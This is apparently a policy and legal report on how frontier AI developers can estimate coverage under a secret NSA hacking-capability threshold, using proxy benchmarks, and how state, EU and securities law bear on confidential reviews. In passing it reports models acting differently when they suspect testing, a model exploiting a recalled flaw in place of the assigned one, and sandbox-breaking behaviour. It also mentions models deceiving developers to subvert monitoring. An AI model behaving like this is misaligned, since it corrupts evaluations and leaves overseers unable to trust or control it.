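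A good proxy test measures skills that NSA probably cares about and includes tasks that the best models still fail. It also needs published scores for models that officials have already reacted to, so a developer can compare its own model with them.

Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's system card and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which tabulates results for several models. The rest come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular; Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*; and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

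| Test | What the model has to do | Recent scores | Main limit as a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | GPT-6 Astra 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% | The best models have no room to improve |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, Mythos 5.2 39.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% | Developers set different limits, and some tasks are unsolvable |
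| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines | GPT-6 Astra 85.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1% | OpenAI found the public grader inadequate |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | GPT-6 Astra 88.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.9% | GPT-6 Astra reaches 99.2% with four attempts |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current software and hardware | GPT-6 Astra 38%, GPT-5.6 Sol 15% | A developer probably needs Irregular to run it |
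| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many stages | GPT-6 Astra 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27% | It has only ten scenarios |
| Zero Energy | Break into a simulated company network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none | It no longer separates the strongest models |

NIST's center has used ExploitBench, but GPT-6 Astra got full marks on it even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a 2024 flaw it recalled. OpenAI built a private version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. Memory may not explain all of Astra's drop from full marks, because OpenAI discusses the newer results in terms of full code execution, while ExploitBench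 also gives credit for partial progress.

Zero Energy shows how quickly a proxy can become useless. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

ExploitGym and FrontierCyber have the most room left for higher scores. No model tested has solved any of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges. A developer should be careful when comparing ExploitGym scores across companies, because OpenAI limited how much text a model could produce but not how long it worked, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two or six hours.

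Tests of exploiting flaws are probably better proxies than tests of finding them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model and Opus 5 found flaws in open-source software at similar rates, in 78.7% and 79.4% of trials. But Mythos 5.1 hijacked the program on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only 4. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 built working attacks in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. A developer that counted only discovered flaws could not have told the models apart, although Anthropic reserves one of them for vetted users.

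Small developers may struggle to get comparison scores. The figures above mostly describe models without their safeguards, and outsiders usually can't use those versions. A company that ran ExploitGym on the public Fable 5.1 would mostly measure Opus 4.8, because Anthropic passes blocked hacking requests to that older model. The company would have to rely on published scores and copy the test settings as closely as it could.

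Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted a similar increase for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model recognizes only one of the two tests, the proxy or NSA's, its scores could differ for reasons unrelated to skill.

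At least one open-ended trial on real software is worth adding. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but no hints, and it built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Such a trial is expensive and hard to score, but officials may find its result easier to interpret than a percentage.

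A company's own danger threshold is a poor guide to the government's. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" level for hacking, and officials still asked it to limit the launch. Developers also label risk differently from one another. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, while Anthropic placed both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 in the lower of its two risk tiers. Mowshowitz did not know how to find out what results would have changed Anthropic's mind about Mythos 5.2.

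### What developers disclose about government testing

Most major releases come with a system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety. These cards could help others guess the threshold if they described the government's tests, but the available statements are brief. In its card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and had limited the preview at the officials' request.

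The public record for GPT-6 Astra is slightly better. On August 7, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model. It launched Astra 27 days later, on September 3. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that Sam Altman told reporters that day that officials in the White House's voluntary review had not requested changes to the model's safety measures. If the agencies received the model only after the August statement, they took less than the 30 days the order allows, but when they got access isn't public.

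Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card refers to "external evaluators" in its general account of outside testing but names no government agency there. Help Net Security listed Britain's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR as testers of Mythos 5.2. American agencies may have tested the model without appearing in that list.

Other developers can learn from Altman's remarks that a very capable model got through the review with its safeguards unchanged, but not what score led to the review or whether NSA formally designated the model as covered.

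### Estimating the chance of coverage

A developer has to guess where the threshold would fall on its proxy test, and past official reactions offer some evidence. On ExploitGym, noze lists 22.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July apparently without objection, and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials asked OpenAI to hold back. A developer might therefore guess a threshold of about 26%. But officials are not known to have used the classified benchmark in either case, and they may compare models with the state of the art, which has since risen above 40%.

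Training compute is a cruder check. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that legislation in California, New York and Illinois defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm thought the federal definition was unlikely to cover many more models. A company whose model used far less compute than this can probably stop here, unless the model is unusually good at hacking for its size.

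The developer also has to decide how far off its guess might be. Let *s* be the model's score on the proxy test, *μ* the guessed threshold on the same scale, and *σ* the uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation. If the possible errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the model is covered is

*p* = Φ((*s* − *μ*)/*σ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A model that scores exactly at the guess, *μ*, has a 50% chance of being covered. The chance is 16% at one *σ* below *μ* and 84% at one *σ* above it.

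The uncertainty, *σ*, should include errors in the proxy test as well as doubt about the threshold. Suppose the guess of the threshold could easily be off by 8 points, the proxy and the classified test typically disagree by 5, and repeated runs vary by 3. If these errors are independent, *σ* is √(8² + 5² + 3²), or about 10 points.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company's model scores 62 on an in-house hacking test. The company guesses that the threshold is 70, with an uncertainty of 10, so *p* is Φ(−0.8), or about 0.212.

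The company would lose 3 days by asking the government whether the model is covered. If it releases a covered model without a review, it expects a 50% chance that officials intervene, and it would lose 40 days if they did. Given a 0.212 probability that the model is covered, it would lose 0.212 × 0.5 × 40 = 4.2 days on average by not asking, so asking takes less time even though the model is probably not covered.

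The two choices break even when *p* is 3 ÷ (0.5 × 40) = 0.15, at a score of about 60. If the company is less sure of its guess and sets *σ* at 15, the break-even score falls to about 54. A company that knows less about the threshold should therefore ask about more of the models that seem to be below it.

The example so far assumes that the review adds no delay because it runs alongside other work. If the review instead delays the release by 30 days, asking adds 3 + 0.212 × 30 = 9.4 days, and the company is better off not asking.

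| Proxy score | Chance of coverage | Days lost by not asking | Days lost by asking, review alongside other work | Days lost by asking, review as extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.5 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 16% | 3.2 | 3 | 7.8 |
| 62 | 21% | 4.2 | 3 | 9.4 |
| 70 | 50% | 10.0 | 3 | 18.0 |
| 80 | 84% | 16.8 | 3 | 28.2 |

With a full 30-day delay, asking is never worthwhile in this example, whatever the model's score. Even with a covered model, the company would lose 30 days for certain to avoid an expected loss of 20. For the model that scores 62, asking is worthwhile only if the review adds less than about 6 days to the schedule. A company that wants to make the review worthwhile should therefore work on reducing that delay before refining its estimate of the threshold.

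The result depends on other guesses too. The example assumes a 40-day intervention, about twice as long as the 19-day Fable 5 shutdown. With a 19-day intervention, not asking would cause an average delay of only 2.0 days, less than the 3 days for asking. The example also assumes that a review removes all risk of an intervention, but Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 after testing it with the government. If a review only halved the risk for a covered model, asking would cause an average delay of 5.1 days, more than not asking. Officials also didn't need a classified threshold to intervene in June, so a model below the threshold could still face an intervention.

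The most serious omission is harm to other people. The calculation counts only the developer's lost days, but if a developer releases a dangerous model without a review and criminals use it to attack hospitals, patients suffer much of the harm. Early access could let the government and trusted partners repair some systems first. In the version with extra delay, the company loses about 5 more days by asking than by not asking. It should still ask if it thinks that reviewing a covered model prevents harm worth more than about 24 days of its own delay. Nobody can measure that harm precisely, but leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero.

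### When to ask, and how to fit in 30 days

Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask about models still under development, but officials reportedly prefer to test nearly finished ones. A developer can therefore tell officials early that a model is coming, agree on the terms of access, and later hand over a version close to release. It should update its estimate after each major stage of training, because a model can cross the break-even score between two stages.

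Staying silent may not keep a model out of the benchmark, because NSA could presumably test it after its public launch.

Before handing over a model, a company should ask in writing whether the weights, the parameters that make up the model, will leave its servers, which agencies may use the model and for what, when their access ends, and what results the company will receive. Latham & Watkins expected that limits on the government's access to weights would matter to many developers' decisions. Ropes & Gray noted that a foreign developer could raise national security concerns in its home country by giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

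The 30 days are a maximum, not a waiting period. According to Federal News Network, David Sacks said that companies could run the review alongside their other preparations, and that lawyers had told him these were calendar days.

The following schedule is also invented. It gives officials three weeks to decide whether the model is covered and trusted partners two weeks to use it, about the length of the GPT-5.6 preview.

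| Days before public launch | The developer's work | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Finishes main training and runs the proxy tests | Starts testing whether the model is covered |
| 44 | Improves safeguards, works with outside testers and drafts the system card | Begins up to 30 days of access, and discusses partners |
| 14 | Gives trusted partners access and fixes problems they find | Ends its access |
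| 0 | Releases the model or the fallback | Has no approval to give under the order |

A company that would have spent 65 days on testing and safeguards anyway loses almost no time. One that normally launches 30 days after training loses 35 days, far more than the 6-day delay that is tolerable in the worked example. Both companies should wait for officials to answer before announcing a date, and should repeat the proxy tests on the final version.

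### Preparing a fallback release

A fallback, such as a model with weaker hacking skills, lets the company release something useful on the planned date. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as not more capable overall than Fable 5. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic deliberately avoided training it on hacking tasks. Opus 5 matched Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price, and its safeguards blocked requests 85% less often. Mowshowitz expected this approach to gain only some time, because Opus 5 was already closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on dangerous tasks.

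A company can also release the new model but send risky requests to an older one. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did, because its filters caught the requests in every hacking test and sent them to the older model. This approach depends on the filters working, which was the issue in the June dispute over Fable 5. It also may not change whether the new model is covered, if NSA tests the underlying model without filters.

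Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would go first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Other users could have the rest of the model sooner.

The company has to test the fallback and reserve computing power for it before launch, whichever option it chooses. It should also be able to limit access to verified groups of customers at short notice, which Anthropic could not do in June.

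### Keeping dated records

Good records let a company show what it knew and when. They should include:

- Test results: the model version, settings, number of attempts and any safeguards in use.
- The coverage estimate: the values of *s*, *μ* and *σ* and the reasons for them, written down before the government answers.
- Contacts with officials: who spoke to whom, when, what they asked for and what the company provided.
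- Comparisons: how older and competing models performed on the same tasks.

The June dispute shows why the last two matter. The two sides still disagree about how much warning Anthropic received, and the company had to run its comparisons with other models during the shutdown. It could not have prepared for Amazon's exact findings, but a developer that already has a set of comparison tests could respond to such a claim sooner.

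Some records have to stay private. OpenAI's leadership approved Astra's safeguards on the basis of an internal report, and the company published a summary without the details that might help attackers. Its system card also has a dated change log, where OpenAI noted, for example, that it had corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in the test setup. Employees with clearances must keep classified information out of such files, and the government's answer about whether a model is covered may be classified. If the answer is unclassified, the company can use it to improve its next estimate of the threshold. For example, a company that learns that a model scoring 62 was not covered can raise its estimate, at least until NSA changes the test.

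### Plans for customers

A company that builds products on a frontier model needs a plan for losing access to it, whatever the reason. Buying the same model from a second cloud provider does not help much. Fable 5.2 is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, but a government order against the model could end access through all three at once.

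A customer may also lose access to all of one developer's models, for example if the government barred its contractors from using them. The best backup depends on which of these losses would hurt the customer most.

| What happens | Same model on another cloud | Older model from the same developer | Model from another developer | Open model on the customer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials or the developer withdraw one model | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
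| The customer can no longer use one developer | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Officials restrict all closed models above some level | Fails | Probably works | Works if the model is below that level | Probably works |

An older model from the same developer is usually the easiest backup to switch to, because the customer's software needs few changes. Such a backup would have been enough in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed online.

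Customers can ask for contract terms that make a withdrawal less costly:

- The supplier gives notice of any restriction as soon as the law allows.
- It keeps a named older model available for a set period.
- It refunds prepaid fees, or lets the customer end the contract, if an outage lasts longer than an agreed number of days.
- It discloses whether access depends on users' nationality or location.
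- It identifies which model answered each request.

The last term matters even when nothing has gone wrong. A security company that pays for Fable 5.2 may already receive some answers from Opus 4.8, and it needs to know which ones before relying on them. Customers that need the stronger version can apply in advance to Anthropic's verification program. Vetting might also shorten an outage. In June, a small group of approved American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 five days before the public regained access to Fable 5.

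How much work to put into a backup depends on the expected loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a customer who lost a model for 19 days would lose 60 days of engineers' work, and that this has a 10% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 6 days of work a year. Spending 2 or 3 days a year to check that the product runs acceptably on another model is reasonable, but spending 30 days to build a complete second system is not. A hospital or bank whose service cannot stop for even a day would expect a much larger loss and might need the second system.

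## Public laws and commitments that apply during a confidential review

A developer that has promised the government confidentiality must still publish some facts about its model and report others to state and foreign authorities. These duties mostly concern the company's own tests and safeguards, which the government usually has no power to classify. They are more likely to conflict with the confidentiality promise over details of the review that are unclassified but that the company has agreed not to disclose.

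### The California and New York laws

California's frontier model law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

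Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
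|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | The same, but it must describe the company's methods "in detail" |
| Model report | Due by the time the developer deploys a new frontier model | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having reason to believe one occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
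| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months | The same |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement that names their main owners |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York has already opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that a similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

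These laws use a different standard from NSA's test. They concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that only helped human hackers might exceed NSA's threshold without posing a catastrophic risk under these laws.

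A developer can write its safety framework without knowing the classified threshold, because the framework has to describe the developer's own thresholds. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national standards. The developer can cite NIST's published guidance for this, but it can't truthfully claim to incorporate a classified benchmark it hasn't seen.

### When a model report is due, and what it can leave out

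Giving the government a model to test does not trigger the model report. Both states' definitions of deployment exclude access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model." This exclusion might not apply if agencies mainly used the model for their own work during the 30 days.

A trusted partner, such as a bank or power company, that uses a new model to find flaws in its own network is using the model more than evaluating it. If partners get access 14 days before the public, the developer should therefore assume that its report is due when partners get access, and that finishing its system card on launch day would be too late.

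Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and how much third-party evaluators were involved. Neither law defines "third-party evaluator", so it is unclear whether a government agency counts. A report that listed private testers but omitted NSA could mislead readers, though the company might have no choice.

Both laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A classified test result clearly qualifies for redaction, but a harmless, unclassified detail may not, even if the developer promised officials to keep it confidential, because a private promise is not one of the permitted reasons. A developer should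 check for this conflict before signing the confidentiality terms.

Keeping the unredacted version can also be difficult, because a company without approved storage can't lawfully hold a classified document at all, let alone for five years. The simplest solution is to write the report from unclassified material, so that there is nothing classified to remove.

### Incidents and employees

The states define a critical safety incident more narrowly than the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an "SI control incident". Most categories in the states' definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If an agent made an unauthorized payment, usually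 only the federal guidance would cover it.

Suppose government testers tell a company's cleared staff classified details of a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline could start running as soon as the company has enough facts to reasonably believe the incident occurred. The redaction rules in the two state laws cover documents a developer publishes, not incident reports. Federal secrecy law would still forbid the company to pass on the classified details. But the states require little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement", so the company could ask NSA to approve a few unclassified sentences. It should arrange this before a review begins, because 72 hours is very little time to find the right official.

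Incident reports are exempt from both states' public records laws. The states may share them with the federal government, so a company should expect federal officials to compare what it reported to the state with what it told them.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer cannot use a contract to stop them from telling California's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A broad nondisclosure agreement for a federal review could conflict with this rule, so the safest course is to state that the agreement doesn't restrict protected disclosures. Employees who hold classified information would still have to use federal channels authorized to receive it.

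California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a developer joins the review by signing such a contract, the contract's terms might override some state duties. It is not publicly known whether the framework uses such contracts, and California officials would have to see the terms to judge whether they conflict with the law. New York's law has no similar exception.

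### Whether a secret federal standard could satisfy the states

Both laws let state officials accept federal rules in place of their own, but only for incident reporting. A developer could not use this option to avoid publishing a safety framework or a model report.

State officials must first adopt a regulation that names the federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document's reporting standards must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal version, and violates state law if it doesn't. Voluntary federal guidance can therefore become binding on a company that chooses it.

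The October incident practices are a plausible candidate because they are public and cover reporting. State officials would have to decide whether the practices' voluntary and sometimes conditional wording is equivalent to a fixed deadline.

The classified benchmark would not qualify, because it measures what a model can do and has no known rules for reporting incidents. The review framework might contain such rules, but no published account mentions any. Neither statute expressly requires a federal document to be public, but state officials would have to read it to compare it with their own law. California's rulemaking procedures also generally require that affected people be able to obtain any document a regulation incorporates.

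New York requires developers that follow a federal substitute to send the state copies of their reports when they send them to federal authorities. They could not do this with a classified report unless the state's office had staff with security clearances and systems approved for classified information.

A secret threshold would also be a poor basis for updating California's definitions. By January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers could tell in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders could verify this. The current computing-power threshold meets the first criterion fairly well, but NSA's meets neither because it is secret.

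### No federal preemption so far

Federal law can override state law, but Congress has not passed a statute that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the task force would argue, among other things, that some of these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) explains that creating the task force did not by itself change any company's duties, because the executive branch would have to win in court.

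The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It argued that the law compelled discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics. That argument has little bearing on safety reports for frontier models.

Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have narrowed. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, to preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy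 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A developer should prepare for New York's January deadlines and not count on Congress to preempt them.

### The EU AI Act and foreign testers

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' limit, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that limit or of learning that it will. This notice could come months before an American review begins.

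Developers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. They keep technical documentation that the Commission can request, but they don't have to publish most of it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for its own evaluation. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

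Many developers use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits them to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. That exception would cover a classified result, but probably not an unclassified one that the company had agreed to keep private.

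Unlike the California and New York laws, the Act has no clause for accepting American standards. Developers may show compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. A company could offer American test results as part of its evidence, but the Commission could give little weight to a test whose questions, scores and threshold it could not see.

Conner listed as an open question whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer would lose Britain's AI Security Institute as an experienced tester but would not breach British law, because the institute tests models by agreement. The European Commission can compel access, so the developer might have to break its American terms, break European law or keep the model out of Europe.

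A restriction that ended with the 30-day review would cause fewer problems, since most of the European duties tied to a launch arise later. The company would also have to choose trusted partners carefully, because supplying the model to a partner in Europe could count as putting it on the European market, even without a public release.

### What a company can tell investors

Companies may usually stay silent about a review, but they can't mislead investors by disclosing only part of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, and it applies to private companies too. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, but that leaving out a fact does if the omission makes another statement misleading.

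If officials have just asked a company to delay a model, the company misleads investors by saying that it will launch the model in March and knows of no obstacle. This is true even if it has promised to keep the request confidential. It could instead give no launch date. Saying that the government "could" intervene is also risky once the government has done so. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because it had described security problems as only a possibility after discovering one.

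A separate rule requires companies to leave classified information out of documents they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and to file a statement from the responsible agency that the information is classified or awaiting a classification decision. That statement could itself reveal that something important had happened. The rule does not cover information that is confidential but unclassified.

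Executives and employees who know that a review will delay an important model should avoid trading the company's shares until the delay is public. A private company may need to postpone a sale of employees' shares.

### What it can tell customers

A company's statements to customers must also be accurate. Both state laws prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A 2024 rule from the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, prohibits businesses from falsely implying that the government endorses them.

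| Possible statement | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| "US agencies had access to the model before release." | The company's confidentiality terms may forbid it to say so |
| "Officials asked for no changes." | Customers may take this to mean that officials found the model safe |
| "The government approved this model." | The order provides for no approval, so the statement is probably misleading |
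| "This is not a covered frontier model." | NSA's decision may be classified, and it could change |
| "We do not comment on government reviews." | The statement gives the answer away if the company uses it only for covered models |

Sam Altman used a version of the second statement when GPT-6 Astra launched in September. It seems to have caused OpenAI no trouble, but a company that repeats such a remark in its advertising should add that the review involves no approval. Stock offering documents must carry a similar disclaimer, stating that the Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, because buyers might otherwise assume approval.

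The last statement works only if the company uses it every time. If the company says "not covered" about three models and "no comment" about a fourth, customers can guess that the fourth is covered. A company should choose its wording before the first review and have officials confirm that the wording is unclassified.

A developer should also prepare for leaks. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the limited GPT-5.6 preview in June confirmed earlier media leaks. After a leak, a developer may have only hours to decide what to say, and a hasty denial could do more legal damage than the leak itself.

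A favorable review is little help if someone later disputes the company's claims. California sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A company facing such a suit could not simply show the court a classified test result in its defense, so it would need unclassified records of its own tests.

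### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is separate from the review framework. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies committed to four layers of control, in wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

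1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
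4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The Accord has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Business Standard noted that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

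The companies agreed to some dates at a meeting on December 3, and CNA (2026) listed those dates from a White House statement. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and unexpected access to other systems |
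| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have the minimum standards that the auditor will check. The first audits will probably cover how a company has designed its controls, since there will be little record of how well they work. Companies only "aim" to hold the board committee meeting by the end of January.

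State law could make parts of the Accord enforceable. If a large developer includes the four layers in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, it must follow them or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even a company that leaves them out could face legal trouble for falsely claiming to comply with the Accord. Cautious lawyers may therefore keep the published commitments vague, which would make them less useful to the public.

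### What an external auditor can check

An auditor can do most of the work the Accord describes without seeing any classified criteria. "Operating as intended" refers to what the company intended, so the auditor compares the controls with the company's own written standards. Useful checks include:

- Whether the company tested the same version of the model that it released, with the settings it reported.
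- Whether access logs match the list of people who were allowed to use the model.
- Whether the company reported incidents on time and fixed their causes.
- Whether its public statements agree with its internal records.
- Whether it contacted the government when its own policy required it to.

The auditor can also test the monitoring directly. Suppose the auditor plants 200 simulated violations in an agent's activity logs and the monitor detects 190 of them. The measured detection rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97% for similar violations. If the company's standard is 90%, the monitor passes. The auditor can report this result without knowing what NSA thinks of the model, but cannot tell whether federal officials would consider 90% high enough, a problem Anthropic also faced in June.

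Without the threshold, an auditor also can't determine whether a model should count as covered or whether NSA scored it correctly. The auditor could still check the company's own estimate by confirming that staff wrote it down before the government answered, included the main sources of error and did not discard unfavorable test runs. These checks would show that staff made the estimate honestly, but not that it was correct.

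The company's confidentiality terms could narrow the audit further. The framework reportedly limits who may handle a model under review, so an auditor might have to wait until the review ends to test the model. The company should ask for permission to show the auditor its unclassified correspondence with officials. Otherwise the auditor would have to rely on management's account of what the government said.

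Hiring an auditor with a security clearance would solve only part of this problem. NSA would still have to agree that the auditor needed to know the criteria, and the auditor could report classified findings only to directors who also had clearances and a need to know. A board committee with one cleared member could not discuss those findings as a group, although its job under the Accord is to make sure the company fixes whatever the auditor finds.

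## Legal limits on unpublished criteria, and proposals to publish more

A developer harmed by unpublished criteria would have its best chance in court after officials ordered it to withdraw a model. It could then demand their reasons and unclassified evidence. A court is very unlikely to make NSA disclose the classified threshold, so critics of the secrecy mostly want the administration or Congress to publish more in advance.

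### Fair notice and the chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law", so officials cannot punish people for breaking a rule they had no way of knowing. The leading recent case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission had found that brief swearing and nudity in several broadcasts violated its decency rules. The Supreme Court threw out the decisions because the commission had announced its stricter policy only after the broadcasts aired.

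*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) is closer to a developer's situation because it concerned a technical standard. The Environmental Protection Agency fined General Electric $25,000 for how it recycled a contaminated solvent. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation of its own rule but canceled the fine, because the company could not have worked it out from the agency's public statements.

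A developer could cite these cases if officials fined it for releasing a model above a threshold it had never seen, but Executive Order 14409 sets no such fine. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did threaten penalties. It told the company exactly what to stop doing, so Anthropic had fair notice of the ban, even though it did not know what standard its safeguards had failed.

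Due process also normally gives people a chance to respond when the government takes their property. The leading national security case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The government didn't show the company any evidence. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that Ralls was entitled to notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could withhold the classified evidence.

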